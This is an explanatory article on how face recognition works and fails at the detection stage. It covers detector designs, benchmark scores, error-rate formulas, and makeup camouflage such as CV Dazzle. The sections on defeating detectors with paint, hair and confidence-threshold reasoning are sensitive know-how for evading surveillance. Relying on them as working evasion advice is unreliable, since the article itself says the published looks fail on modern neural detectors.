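# How face recognition fails when the face is not detected: makeup, accessories and evidence from systems in use

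## What are the two stages of face recognition, and what happens when the first one fails?

Face recognition automatically compares a face in a photograph or video with stored faces to confirm or find out who someone is. People use it to unlock their phones, airports use it at passport and boarding gates, exam companies use it to check who is sitting a test at home, and police forces use it to look for wanted people in a crowd.

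Most face recognition systems work in two stages. A detector finds the faces in an image, then a matcher turns each one into a list of numbers and compares that list with the stored ones. The matcher receives only what the detector passes on, so it can't recognize a face that the detector missed. Adam Harvey, an artist who in 2010 designed hairstyles and makeup meant to hide faces from detectors, made this point to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. In the same article, John Magee, a computer scientist at Clark University, distinguished between hiding that there is a face at all (detection evasion) and hiding whose face it is (match evasion, which many research papers call "dodging"). Makeup or glasses that achieve one may not achieve the other.

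### From camera image to similarity score

Suppose a camera above a station entrance takes one picture of a woman walking in. The picture starts as about 2 million pixel values, according to *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of the technology. The detector processes these values, draws a rectangle around each candidate face and gives it a confidence score. It then discards any candidate whose score falls below a set value, called the detection threshold.

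The system then locates landmarks on the face, typically five: the two eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. To align the face, it uses these points to rotate, scale and shift the image until the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions, then crops it to 112 by 112 pixels. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026), which describes a robot that greets people by name, reports that the robot's matcher can process an unaligned crop, but that alignment improves the results considerably, especially for faces at an angle or partly covered.

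Many systems now check whether the crop's quality is good enough for comparison. Ngan (2021), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software, set out the three meanings of "quality" in the international standard on sample quality. One is utility, a prediction of how far a sample will help or harm recognition, so a photograph of the back of someone's head has no utility even if it is sharp and well lit. When a sample fails the check, the system may capture another. *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2021), the international standard for measuring such systems, includes this option in its general model. Products run the check at different points, and some don't run one at all.

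The matcher turns the aligned crop into an embedding, which in this example is a list of 512 numbers. It has been trained to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for photographs of different people. The system usually compares two embeddings by computing their cosine similarity. It treats each embedding as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the score exceeds the matching threshold, the system declares the two faces to be the same person.

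That last number is not a probability, and no single value of it means "same person" in every system. The robot receptionist declares a match at 0.4. *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (2025), which tested a quality filter on closed-circuit camera images, used 0.5. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a design for finding missing people at mass gatherings, uses 0.72. All three use matchers from the same family, ArcFace. The threshold depends on which errors the designers want to avoid and on how they prepared the crops. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tested eight ways of preparing the face and found that a threshold set for one works poorly with others.

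### One stored face or a watchlist

The system compares the embedding with one or many stored faces, depending on the task. In verification, a person claims an identity, and the system compares the new face with the one stored for that identity. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it by face. In identification, the system searches many stored faces and returns a list of candidates, which may be empty. A watchlist is a collection of stored faces of people an operator wants to find.

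The crowd-search design is an example of identification. Someone uploads a photograph of a missing person, and the software aligns and embeds it in the same way as the faces from the cameras. A score above 0.72 creates an event with the time and the camera's position, and after confirmation everyone using the app inside the event grounds gets a notice on their phone. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* reports a precision of 0.93 (the share of declared matches that were right) and a recall of 0.81 (the share of true matches found) on a validation set of 200 image pairs. The set is small and consists of prepared pairs, so these figures don't show what share of missing people walking past a camera the system would find.

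Identification is harder than verification because every additional stored face is another opportunity for a wrong match. If a single comparison of two different people produces a false match with probability FMR, then a search of N stored faces produces at least one with a probability of roughly

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

A false match rate of one in a million is negligible when a face is compared with one stored face, but with a watchlist of 10,000 it comes to about 1% per search. A station with 50,000 passers-by a day would then see around 500 false alerts daily. ISO/IEC offers the formula behind this estimate as a first approximation only, for testers to check against observed errors, because some search methods do not compare faces one by one.

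An operator can cut the false alerts by raising the matching threshold, and pays for it in missed people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, measured the price on a collection of police photographs of 12 million people. With good portraits and no threshold, the best algorithms failed to put the right person at the top of the list in not much more than 0.1% of searches. That setting suits investigators, who look through the candidates themselves. When the testers set the threshold so that only one search in a thousand for an absent person returned anybody, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in the collection, and the others missed more than 8%. Those algorithms are now more than five years old, and the figures serve here to show the trade-off. (The test series continues, split into recognition and image analysis,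 as NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*.)

### Four ways for the first stage to fail

The simplest failure is that the detector misses the face of a person in view. The face may be too far away, turned aside, badly lit or covered by a scarf, or the person may be trying to avoid detection.

A detector can also report a face that does not belong to anyone present, and printed faces are a common cause. When Grother and colleagues cleaned their test images, they removed pictures of faces in tattoos, on T-shirts and in photographs on the wall behind the subject, along with many side views. The measured miss rate fell for every algorithm, so some of the errors previously attributed to the software came from the images. In a separate presentation on image quality, Grother (2021) proposed a test in which software counts every face in a picture, including those of people in the background, because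 an application that expects one face may pick up the wrong one. For example, it may send the matcher the face on a traveller's T-shirt instead of the traveller's own.

In other cases the detector finds the right face but locates it inaccurately. The rectangle may cut off the chin, or the left-eye landmark may land on the eyebrow, and alignment then tilts or stretches the crop. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of a related field with the same early steps, notes that such an error carries through to every later stage. The matcher still returns a score, but it is lower than it would be if the face had been located accurately.

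Finally, the system may find the face and locate it correctly, but then discard it because it fails the quality check. To the user this looks exactly like a missed face, but a better detector would not help, while a better camera or a more lenient quality filter might.

Testers count these failures in different places, which makes published error rates easy to misread.

| What goes wrong | What the matcher receives | How a test usually counts it |
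|---|---|---|
| No face reported | Nothing | Failure to acquire |
| False face reported | A crop with no face, or somebody else's | A needless search, which may end in a false match; a false non-match if it displaced the right face |
| Face located wrongly | A badly cropped or tilted face | Usually a false non-match |
| Face rejected as poor | Nothing | Failure to acquire |

Failure to acquire means that the system obtained no usable face from a person who was present. The ISO/IEC definition also covers cameras that fail to take the picture and software that cannot extract features from it. A false non-match occurs when the system obtains a usable face, compares it with the same person's stored face and scores the pair too low. The standard allows testers to break failures to acquire down by cause, and readers need that breakdown to judge the detector. A combined figure of 10% could mean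 that the detector missed one person in ten, or that it missed nobody and the quality filter rejected one in ten.

### Refusal at a gate, silence in the street

A missed face has opposite consequences in different settings, depending on what the person is implicitly claiming. Someone who holds up a phone or walks up to a gate is claiming to be known to the system, which *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) calls a positive claim. Acceptance requires a usable face and a match, so if the detector finds nothing, the phone stays locked or the gate stays shut. The user notices at once and moves into better light, takes off her hat, types a passcode or goes to the officer at the desk. Many systems allow several attempts, and these falsely reject a person only if every attempt ends in a missed face or a failed comparison.

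Boarding gates show that the effect of missing a face depends more on whether the person wants to be recognised than on how many faces are stored. NIST describes a US pilot, begun in late 2018, in which a camera photographed each passenger and the system searched for a match among pictures of everyone expected on the flight. This was identification against a list of many people, but the passengers wanted to be found because a match let them board without showing a boarding pass (and recorded the departure of foreign visitors for the passport authorities). A passenger whom the camera failed to pick up would still be at the gate, in front of the airline's staff.

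A person who walks past a police camera is in effect making a negative claim, that she is not on the watchlist. If the system doesn't detect her face, it computes no embedding, runs no search and raises no alert, so the operator sees the same screen as if an unlisted stranger had passed. Mansfield and Wayman pointed out that a system for checking negative claims may, depending on its rules, wrongly accept one when it fails to capture an image. A welfare office that photographs applicants to catch people applying twice can require another photograph, but police using a street camera have no way to call back a passer-by whose face the system missed.

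Faces missed in the street also tend to leave no record. In the crowd-search design, an event starts from a camera detection, so a face that the detector misses cannot produce one. ISO/IEC notes that testers of identification systems often deliberately use a similar convention, scoring an unacquired face as a completed search with no candidate. This is reasonable in a test because the testers know who was there, but an operator in the field generally does not. An officer may later spot the person in the raw video, if it survives, but the system's log covers only the faces it processed and has no total of the people who went by. To learn how many it missed, somebody has to count them separately, for instance by sending volunteers past the camera and noting each passage.

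### How missed faces enter the error rate

For a system that checks a claimed identity in a single attempt, the standard formula is

false rejection rate = failure to acquire + (1 − failure to acquire) × false non-match rate

The first term is the share of people from whom the system obtained no usable face. The second is the share of people who remain, multiplied by the proportion of them whom the matcher then failed to recognise. ISO/IEC gives the same expression as an approximation for identification, where the result is the share of listed people whom the search does not rank first.

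A miss rate of 1% on usable faces is realistic for an ordinary matcher working with border photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported a false non-match rate of 1.08% for a newcomer that placed 112th among more than 350 algorithms, with the threshold set to allow one false match in a million.

If the system fails to acquire 5% of faces and the matcher wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, the false rejection rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or 5.95%. Five percentage points of that come from faces that never reached the matcher. If the system fails to acquire 40% of faces, the rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.406, or 40.6%. A perfect matcher would reduce this only to 40%, while halving the failures to acquire would reduce it to 20.8%. With a 1% matcher error rate, the first stage becomes the larger source of error once it fails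 on about 1% of faces.

The matcher can also cause most of the errors. If the detector misses 5% of faces and the matcher fails on 20% of the rest, the total error rate is 24%, of which the matcher accounts for 19 percentage points. Grother and colleagues found similar totals on photographs from kiosks for registered travellers, where error rates often exceeded 20% even with the more accurate algorithms. They attributed the errors to faces cut off at the edge of the picture and heads tilted steeply down. Both conditions could plausibly impair detection as well as matching, so the total alone does not show which stage failed.

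A product can also look more accurate than it is, because testers compute the false non-match rate only over completed comparisons, which excludes faces the system failed to acquire. Mansfield and Wayman noted that stricter quality control can reduce both kinds of matching error while increasing failure to acquire. Suppose a vendor tightens the quality filter so that the false non-match rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, while failure to acquire rises from 5% to 15%. The matcher now appears five times as accurate, but by the formula, the false rejection rate has risen from about 6% to about 15%. ISO/IEC therefore requires testers to measure the acquisition and matching rates at the same quality setting.

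The standard excludes people who deliberately try to subvert the system. Its formulas still apply to them, but a failure-to-acquire rate measured on cooperative travellers cannot be used to estimate the rate among people who wear something designed to defeat the detector.

### Many frames, many chances

A camera that records video gets more than one look. If the chance of success in a single frame is p, and the frames are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in n frames is

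1 − (1 − p)^n

If the system that acquires only 60% of faces has a 60% chance of acquiring a face in each frame, it misses 40% of people with one frame, 6.4% with three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and about 1% with five. At 25 frames a second, a poor detector seems to become a good one in a fifth of a second.

The same calculation shows that hiding from a camera over many frames is hard. Suppose a disguise lets the detector find the face in only 2% of frames. Over 100 frames, or four seconds of walking, the chance that the detector finds the face at least once is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The matcher would still have to recognise the face in that frame, which may be of poor quality, but a face hidden in 98% of frames is not necessarily hidden from the camera. Repeated searches also increase the risk of false alerts, so a 1% chance per search becomes nearly 10% over ten independent searches of the same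 passer-by.

Successive frames are not independent, because they show the same person under the same lamp, at almost the same angle and wearing the same scarf. Whatever hid the face from the detector in one frame is likely to hide it in the next. Suppose a quarter of the people wear something that always prevents detection, and the detector finds each of the others in 80% of frames. The average per frame is still 60%, but after five frames the system has found 75% of the people, rather than the 99% the formula gives, and further frames will not raise that figure.

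The value of n can be smaller than the number of frames. To save computing time, the robot receptionist follows each face from frame to frame and skips recognition while the face's position and orientation stay steady. A hundred frames may therefore produce only a few comparisons.

Mansfield and Wayman made the same point about test design, that ten pairs of samples from each of a hundred people give less certainty than one pair from each of a thousand. ISO/IEC warns that estimates which ignore the link between successive attempts are sometimes quite inaccurate. For verification, it requires testers to run complete transactions, allowing as many attempts as the real system does, and to count how many transactions end in a wrong rejection. For a street camera, the equivalent is to count the people who walked past and how many of them the system found at least once.

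## How does a face detector decide that something is a face?

A face detector divides a picture into thousands or millions of overlapping rectangles and scores how closely each one resembles a face. Engineers have redesigned the scoring method twice since 2001, and each design misses different faces. Viola-Jones, the oldest design covered here, compares light and dark areas. MTCNN (2016) passes candidate faces through a chain of three small neural networks. Later, single-pass detectors score every position in the picture in one run of a larger network.

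### Viola-Jones: light and dark rectangles

*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector that processed 15 pictures a second on a desktop computer of the time. It uses brightness and ignores colour. The detector scans the picture with a window of 24 by 24 pixels, then repeats the scan with larger windows. For a picture of 384 by 288 pixels, the journal version, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004), gives 12 window sizes, each 1.25 times the last, so the largest is about 280 pixels across.

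Inside each window the detector computes features. A feature is the total brightness of the pixels in one rectangle minus the total in a neighbouring rectangle (some features use three or four rectangles). One feature compares the band across the eyes with the band across the upper cheeks, because eyes are usually darker than cheeks. Another compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

Adding up the pixels afresh for every rectangle would be slow, so the detector first computes an integral image. This is a table with one entry per pixel, holding the total brightness of everything above and to the left of that pixel. The total inside any rectangle then takes four lookups, one at each corner:

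total = bottom right + top left − top right − bottom left

The bottom-right entry is the sum of the pixels in the rectangle and in everything above it and to its left. Subtracting the top-right and bottom-left entries removes the extra area, but it subtracts the block diagonally above and to the left of the rectangle twice, so adding the top-left entry corrects for this. Every rectangle needs only these four entries, so summing 500 pixels takes no more computation than summing 10.

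A 24 by 24 window allows 160,000 different features by the 2004 count (the 2001 paper gave over 180,000), which is far too many to compute for every window. Viola and Jones used a method called boosting to pick out the useful ones. In each round, the training software tries every feature on pictures labelled as face or non-face, finds the best cut-off for each feature, and keeps the one that sorts the pictures with the least error. It then gives the wrongly sorted pictures more weight, so the next round is more likely to pick a feature that sorts them correctly.

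Finally, the detector combines the votes of the chosen features. The vote of a feature with error rate e is worth ln((1 − e)/e), so it is worth 2.2 if the feature is wrong on 10% of the weighted pictures and 0.4 if it is wrong on 40%. The features chosen early had error rates of 10% to 30%, and the later ones 40% to 50%. The first few contrasts, such as dark eyes above lighter cheeks, therefore count several times as much as most others.

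### A cascade of tests

A detector that combined 200 features in a single vote found 95% of faces and accepted one non-face window in 14,084, but it needed 0.7 seconds per picture. Nearly all windows contain no face, so Viola and Jones saved time by arranging features in a cascade of 38 stages, with the simplest first. The detector immediately discards a window that fails any stage. The first stage can use only the two eye contrasts. With its cut-off lowered, this stage passed every face in a validation set and rejected 60% of the non-faces. Across 75 million test windows, the detector computed an average of 10 of its more than 6,000 features per window.

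The rates of the stages multiply. Suppose a cascade has ten stages, each of which keeps 99% of the faces that reach it and passes 30% of the non-faces:

faces kept = 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

non-faces passed = 0.30^10 ≈ 0.000006

This cascade misses one face in ten and accepts about 6 of every million non-faces. Across the 75 million windows of the test set, it would produce about 440 false faces, nearly as many as the 507 real faces in the set. Adding stages removes false faces but also loses real ones. If each of 38 stages kept 99% of the real faces that reached it, only 68% would remain at the end. To keep 90%, each stage has to keep 99.7%.

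The early rejection that makes the detector fast can also make it miss unusual faces. If the eyes in a window are no darker than the cheeks, an early stage can reject the window before an ordinary mouth and chin can count in its favour. The same face also appears in neighbouring windows and at other window sizes, but the contrast is missing in all of them. Strong light from below can remove this contrast, and so can paint, which Harvey's makeup designs, known as CV Dazzle, tried to exploit. Tilting the head can also cause a miss, because the detector measures contrast using upright rectangles in fixed positions within the window.

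### MTCNN: three networks in a row

Viola and Jones specified what a feature could look like, and their software selected which ones to use. A convolutional neural network learns the features too. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture, multiplies each number by the value of the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. Further layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters until the network's output matches the labels on its example pictures.

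Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks*, put three such networks in a chain, now known as MTCNN. It works like this:

1. The software makes an image pyramid, a set of copies of the picture at different sizes. The proposal network, P-Net, looks at patches of 12 by 12 pixels, so a face 120 pixels tall fits it in the copy that is a tenth of the original size.
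2. P-Net runs over every copy. For each patch it computes a face score and four corrections, which shift and resize the patch to fit the face better. The software then merges patches that overlap heavily.
3. The refinement network, R-Net, takes each surviving patch, rejects many of them and corrects the rest, and the software merges again.
4. The output network, O-Net, repeats the process with the most detail and also locates the five landmarks used for alignment.

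The networks learn from patches sorted by how well they overlap a labelled face. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A patch with an IoU above 0.65 counts as a face and one below 0.3 as a non-face. Patches between 0.4 and 0.65 train the network only to correct a badly placed box.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors in the face decision (weight 1), the box (0.5) and the landmarks (0.5, or 1 in O-Net). For the face decision, the software learns only from the hardest 70% of examples in each batch. Zhang and colleagues found that learning the landmarks, which alignment needs, also improved the face decision and the boxes.

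Like the older cascade, MTCNN rejects patches early. P-Net is the smallest and crudest of the networks, and O-Net can't recover a face that P-Net has rejected. The pyramid also sets a minimum face size. If the largest copy is the original picture, a face narrower than 12 pixels never fills a patch. Starting from a half-size copy saves much computation but raises the minimum to 24 pixels.

In Zhang and colleagues' own landmark test, MTCNN found no face in 13 pictures, so they cropped the middle of each picture by hand and gave the crop to O-Net. This is reasonable for measuring landmark accuracy, but the published landmark errors therefore include faces that the complete system would have missed.

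### Merging overlapping boxes

All these detectors usually detect the same face several times, in boxes that differ by a few pixels. To get one box per face, most of the neural detectors use non-maximum suppression. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains.

The method cannot distinguish a duplicate detection from a second person's face. If two people stand one behind the other, their face boxes might each be 100 pixels square and offset by 25 pixels horizontally. The boxes share 7,500 square pixels and together cover 12,500, so the IoU is 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring face. Raising the limit above 0.6 would keep both faces but also leave more duplicates.

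A badly placed box can also replace a well-fitted one. If a box over half the face and part of a patterned scarf scores 0.8 and the well-fitted box scores 0.7, the detector discards the well-fitted box. A simple count would still include this as a detected face, but the crop passed to alignment is poor.

### Single-pass detectors

Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *RetinaFace*, replaced the chain with one large network that runs over the picture once. For an input of 640 by 640 pixels, it lays five grids over the picture, the finest with 160 by 160 cells and the coarsest with 10 by 10. In every cell it places three square reference boxes, called anchors. They measure from 16 pixels across on the finest grid to 406 on the coarsest, and there are

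3 × (160² + 80² + 40² + 20² + 10²) = 102,300 of them.

For each anchor, the network computes a confidence score, four corrections that turn the anchor into a fitted box, and the positions of the five landmarks. The software drops boxes that score below the detection threshold and merges the rest.

YOLO, a family of general object detectors, works similarly. Qi, Tan and colleagues (2021) adapted one of them to faces in *YOLO5Face*, arguing that a face is just another object. Their network uses grids of 80, 40 and 20 cells a side, with an optional grid of 10 for large faces. It produces 16 numbers per anchor: four for the box, one for confidence, one for the class of object and ten for the landmark coordinates. *Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) introduces SCRFD, which drops RetinaFace's finest grid to reduce computation and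 does more of its processing in the early layers, where small faces are still visible.

A face detector learns to assign confidence scores by reducing a penalty during training. For a real face, the penalty is usually −ln p, where p is the score the network gave it, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. For background, the penalty is −ln(1 − p). The score therefore reflects how closely something resembles the faces in the training pictures rather than the backgrounds. A face unlike those in the training pictures can get a low score even if a person would spot it at once.

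Anchors also set a minimum face size. RetinaFace's training treats an anchor as a face if its IoU with a labelled face is above 0.5, and as background if it is below 0.3. A face 8 pixels across inside the smallest anchor, which is 16 pixels across, has an IoU of 64/256, or 0.25, so the network is trained to classify that anchor as background. A square face must be more than 11 pixels across to count as a positive example. SCRFD matches faces to anchors by a different rule, but Guo and colleagues note that its training still ignores faces under about 4 pixels.

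### Learning from small and covered faces

Most of these detectors were trained on WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 photographs containing 393,703 labelled faces. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015) gathered the photographs by searching Google and Bing for about 60 kinds of event. Half of the faces are between 10 and 50 pixels tall. The annotators also drew boxes around covered faces, marking them as partially occluded if up to 30% of the face was hidden and heavily occluded if more was.

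Deng and colleagues graded about 199,000 of the faces by how easily a person could place landmarks on them. Nearly half fell into the lowest grade, where an annotator could recognise the face only from its surroundings. A network trained on such examples presumably learns to use hair, shoulders and the outline of the head. RetinaFace also has extra layers that let it take in a wider area around each anchor. Both should make it less dependent than Viola-Jones on visible eyes, although the grading alone isn't proof of that.

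Designers can also change the mix of face sizes in the training pictures. RetinaFace's training cuts random squares out of the photographs and enlarges them, so that the network trains on tiny faces at a more useful size. Guo and colleagues did this too, but also allowed squares up to twice the length of the picture's short side, padded at the edges. Shrinking these larger squares to 640 pixels gives the network many more small faces to learn from. Qi and colleagues stopped turning training pictures upside down because the detector scored better on the benchmark without this step, but that leaves it poorly prepared for the upside-down face of a person lying with their head towards the camera.

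### Scores on WIDER FACE

The same collection is also used for testing, and *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) calls it the de facto benchmark for face detection. Yang and colleagues split the pictures into 40% for training, 10% for validation and 50% for the final test. They did not release the labels for the test pictures, so researchers have to send in their detector's boxes for scoring.

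A box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled face is at least 0.5. At each detection threshold, recall is the share of labelled faces found and precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The benchmark's score, average precision, is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold falls. A score of 96% therefore does not mean that the detector finds 96% of faces in practice.

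Yang and colleagues used EdgeBox, a general program that marks regions likely to contain an object, to define three levels of difficulty. With 8,000 regions per picture, EdgeBox covered 92% of the faces at the easy level, 76% at the medium level and 34% at the hard level. Each level includes the faces from the easier ones, so a detector's score at the hard level overstates how well it finds the difficult faces alone.

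In 2015 Yang and colleagues tried four existing detectors, including Viola-Jones, without retraining them on the new pictures. None scored above 75% on the easy set, and all were below 30% on the hard set. Detectors published between 2019 and 2021 did far better. The following scores are percentages on the validation pictures:

| Detector | Size of test picture | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
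| RetinaFace, smallest version | 640 pixels | 87.8 | 81.2 | 47.3 |
| SCRFD, smallest version | 640 pixels | 90.6 | 88.1 | 68.5 |
| RetinaFace, medium version | 640 pixels | 94.9 | 91.9 | 64.2 |
| SCRFD, largest version | 640 pixels | 96.1 | 94.9 | 85.3 |
| YOLO5Face, largest version | 640 pixels | 96.7 | 95.1 | 86.6 |
| RetinaFace, largest version | Several, up to 1,700 pixels on the short side | 96.9 | 96.1 | 91.8 |

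Guo and colleagues measured the first four rows, Qi and colleagues the fifth and Deng and colleagues the last. On the withheld test pictures, the largest RetinaFace scored 96.3% on easy faces, 95.6% on medium and 91.4% on hard. The larger detectors' scores differ by about two points on easy faces and by more than 27 on hard ones. The small versions, which suit phones and cheap cameras, lose the most accuracy on hard faces.

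Training choices that improve detection of one kind of face can worsen detection of another. When Qi and colleagues left small faces out of the training, the easy score of one of their models rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, but its hard score fell from 83.6% to 82.2%. When Guo and colleagues trained one small detector on more small faces, its hard score rose from 67.3% to 74.5%.

A better detector also helps the matcher, because it locates the landmarks more accurately. Deng and colleagues replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace to find and align the faces in both the training and test pictures, while keeping the design of the ArcFace matcher the same. Accuracy in matching frontal photographs to side views rose from 98.4% to 99.5%. On a well-known set of easier photographs, it rose only from 99.83% to 99.86%.

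### Shrunken pictures and strict thresholds

Most of the scores in the table are for pictures shrunk to 640 pixels on the long side. Many real systems also shrink pictures this way to run faster. A camera like the one above the station entrance, with about 2 million pixels, typically records a picture 1,920 pixels wide. Shrinking it to 640 divides the width of every face by three, so a face 45 pixels across becomes 15. Guo and colleagues calculated that, at the 640-pixel size, 79% of the faces in the hard validation set are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and 52% are smaller than 16 by 16.

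TinaFace, a detector from 2020 that was then among the best on the benchmark, had a hard score of 93.0% with pictures enlarged to 1,650 pixels, 91.4% at about their original size and 81.4% at 640 pixels. The network was the same each time, so the ten-point drop between the original size and 640 pixels comes from the lost detail alone. Running it at 640 pixels took about a third of the computation needed at the original size and a sixth of that needed at 1,650 pixels.

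A detector also misses more faces when its threshold is set high enough to avoid most false detections. Guo and colleagues argue that a real system needs a precision above 98%, because otherwise false faces would keep setting off alarms. TinaFace's score on the hard set at 640 pixels falls from 81.4% to 53.9% when only the part of the precision-recall curve that meets this condition is counted. This means it finds only a little over half of the faces in that set. Even at the original picture size, the score under this condition is 70.6%.

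With a lower threshold, a detector misses fewer faces, but it still misses many in a difficult picture. Deng and colleagues ran RetinaFace on a crowd selfie said to show 1,151 people. With the threshold at 0.5, it found about 900 faces, or 78%.

To avoid detection, a disguise only has to bring a face's score below the threshold. It doesn't have to make the face look like background. If the threshold is 0.5 and the bare face scores 0.9, lowering the score to 0.49 is enough. A face that is already small or badly lit may start at 0.6 and need a much smaller reduction.

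### What the benchmark doesn't test

WIDER FACE consists of single photographs that people took of events and put online, so it can't show whether a detector that misses a face in one video frame finds it in the next. It also counts faces rather than people. A score of 87% on its hard subset is a poor guide to the share of people a camera would miss on a dark street or at a gate, where passengers are close, facing forward and expecting to be photographed.

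The benchmark counts false faces only if they occur in its photographs. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing face detection efficiency*, consider this a serious gap. They used image-generating software to blend human and animal faces, and collected 24,020 blends that RetinaFace detected as faces. Because they kept only those blends, the collection shows that RetinaFace can make this mistake but not how often it does. They also point out that WIDER FACE contains some faces that don't belong to real people, and training on these may make detectors more likely to accept such faces.

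The benchmark also does not test faces that people have altered to avoid detection. Some people in the photographs wear makeup or have part of their face covered, but for other reasons. A detector that finds these faces may well find one partly covered by an ordinary scarf. However, a person who wants to hide can try many designs and keep the one that gives the lowest confidence score, so a detector's average result on ordinary faces does not show how badly it may do against that design. Measuring this takes a separate test with the altered faces in front of a camera. *Got My “Invisibility” Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with printed patches.

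## Can makeup stop a face from being detected?

Makeup can hide a face from the Viola-Jones detector, which compares light and dark rectangles. Adam Harvey demonstrated this with paint and hair in 2010. Neural detectors are much harder to defeat. In a 2021 test on faces with paint or tattoos covering more than two-thirds of their area, three detectors still detected a face in 80% to 86% of the photographs. Nobody appears to have shown that a few lines or patches of makeup reliably hide a real person from a current detector.

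### How CV Dazzle worked

Harvey developed CV Dazzle, short for Computer Vision Dazzle, as his master's thesis at New York University. He named it after the bold patterns that the British navy painted on ships in the First World War. Those patterns left a ship in plain view but made its size and heading hard to judge. Similarly, CV Dazzle leaves the wearer obvious to passers-by and is meant only to stop software from detecting the face.

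Harvey used a genetic algorithm to find out which contrasts the detector relied on most. The algorithm made random changes to many candidate faces, kept those the detector rated most highly and repeated the process. *CV Dazzle*, Harvey's own account of the project, reports that the top-rated faces had dark areas around the eyes, a clear nose bridge, a dark area under the nose and matching left and right halves.

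Harvey's designs removed or reversed those contrasts. He put light colours on dark skin and dark colours on light skin, and let hair fall across the nose bridge or one eye. If pale hair covers an eye and dark paint covers the cheek below it, the eye region is lighter than the cheek, which is the opposite of what the detector's early stages check for. Harvey advised against ordinary makeup because it tends to strengthen the usual contrast, as eyeliner does by darkening the eyes further.

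He checked the designs with OpenCV, a free library of vision software that includes ready-trained Viola-Jones cascades. He ran photographs of five looks through four cascades, three trained on faces seen from the front and one on faces in profile. The software found a face in only one of the 20 combinations, when the profile cascade detected the first look. The search was fairly thorough because the window grew by only 5% at each step (Viola and Jones used 25%), so the software looked for faces at many sizes.

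Harvey's table has no photographs of the same models without makeup. But these cascades usually find a bare face looking straight at the camera, so the makeup and hair very probably caused the misses. The test can't show how well the looks would work in the street, because Harvey used still pictures, posed and lit much like passport photographs. He warns that overhead or more direct light moves the shadows and can change the result.

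Harvey made each design for one algorithm because the design works by disrupting the measurements that algorithm takes. Another popular method of the time, the histogram of oriented gradients, records the directions of edges instead of comparing the brightness of rectangles. Paint that reverses a brightness contrast may leave the edge in place, or even sharpen it. Harvey says that histograms of oriented gradients, neural networks, and systems that use several cameras or infrared light would each need a different strategy. A design also has to suit the wearer's face and hair, so copying a look from a photograph may not work even on the detector it was made for.

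### The published looks and newer detectors

Harvey does not claim that his well-known looks work on neural detectors. The website for his CV Dazzle project, *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage* (2020), showed a face that Viola-Jones could not find, with the note "It does not apply to DCNN face detectors" (deep convolutional neural network). Harvey says he has advised against using the first five looks since 2016, and he thinks security systems dropped Viola-Jones between about 2013 and 2016. The 2020 site added that developers had probably included photographs of the looks in their training data, which would help new detectors find faces made up this way.

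In 2020 he designed two more looks, numbers 6 and 7, to disrupt neural networks by disturbing the geometric relationships between parts of the face. He gives no test results for them.

Harvey's early makeup looks had begun to fail by 2013. Feng and Prabhakaran (2013), in *Facilitating Fashion Camouflage Art*, ran his photographs through SkyBiometry, a commercial system, which found the faces in two of them. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016), in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?*, uploaded a picture of someone in Dazzle-style makeup to Facebook, and its detector found the face too. They note that Facebook did not find every such face, but they give no miss rate for makeup.

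They also edited 100 celebrity photographs to see what would defeat Facebook's detector. It missed only one clearly visible face in the unedited set. When they blurred only the area around the eyes, at the strongest setting, it found about 30% of the faces. So the detector still depended heavily on the eyes, even though it could detect faces through some Dazzle makeup. But blurring completely removes the detail in that area, while makeup leaves the eyes visible unless the wearer covers them.

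Facebook also gave people a reason to avoid detection, not just recognition. If it detected a face but could not identify it, it could ask the uploader's friends to name the person. It did not normally make this request for faces it had not detected.

### Camouflage on 40 celebrities

Feng and Prabhakaran reported that their camouflage made people "unrecognizable" in 82.5% to 100% of cases. They counted a success whenever a system failed to identify the person correctly, whether it found no match or identified them as somebody else, so their results do not show how often a detector missed the face.

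They wanted to help makeup artists decide which part of a face to alter. Their software located 76 landmarks and measured seven parts: the face outline, each eye, each eyebrow, the nose and the lips. It marked a part as prominent if its size or length-to-width ratio fell outside the middle 50% of values from 3,755 photographs. For lips, the middle 50% of ratios ran from 1.57 to 2.19. About half of all people therefore have prominent lips based on the ratio alone, so the software will recommend changing several parts of most faces.

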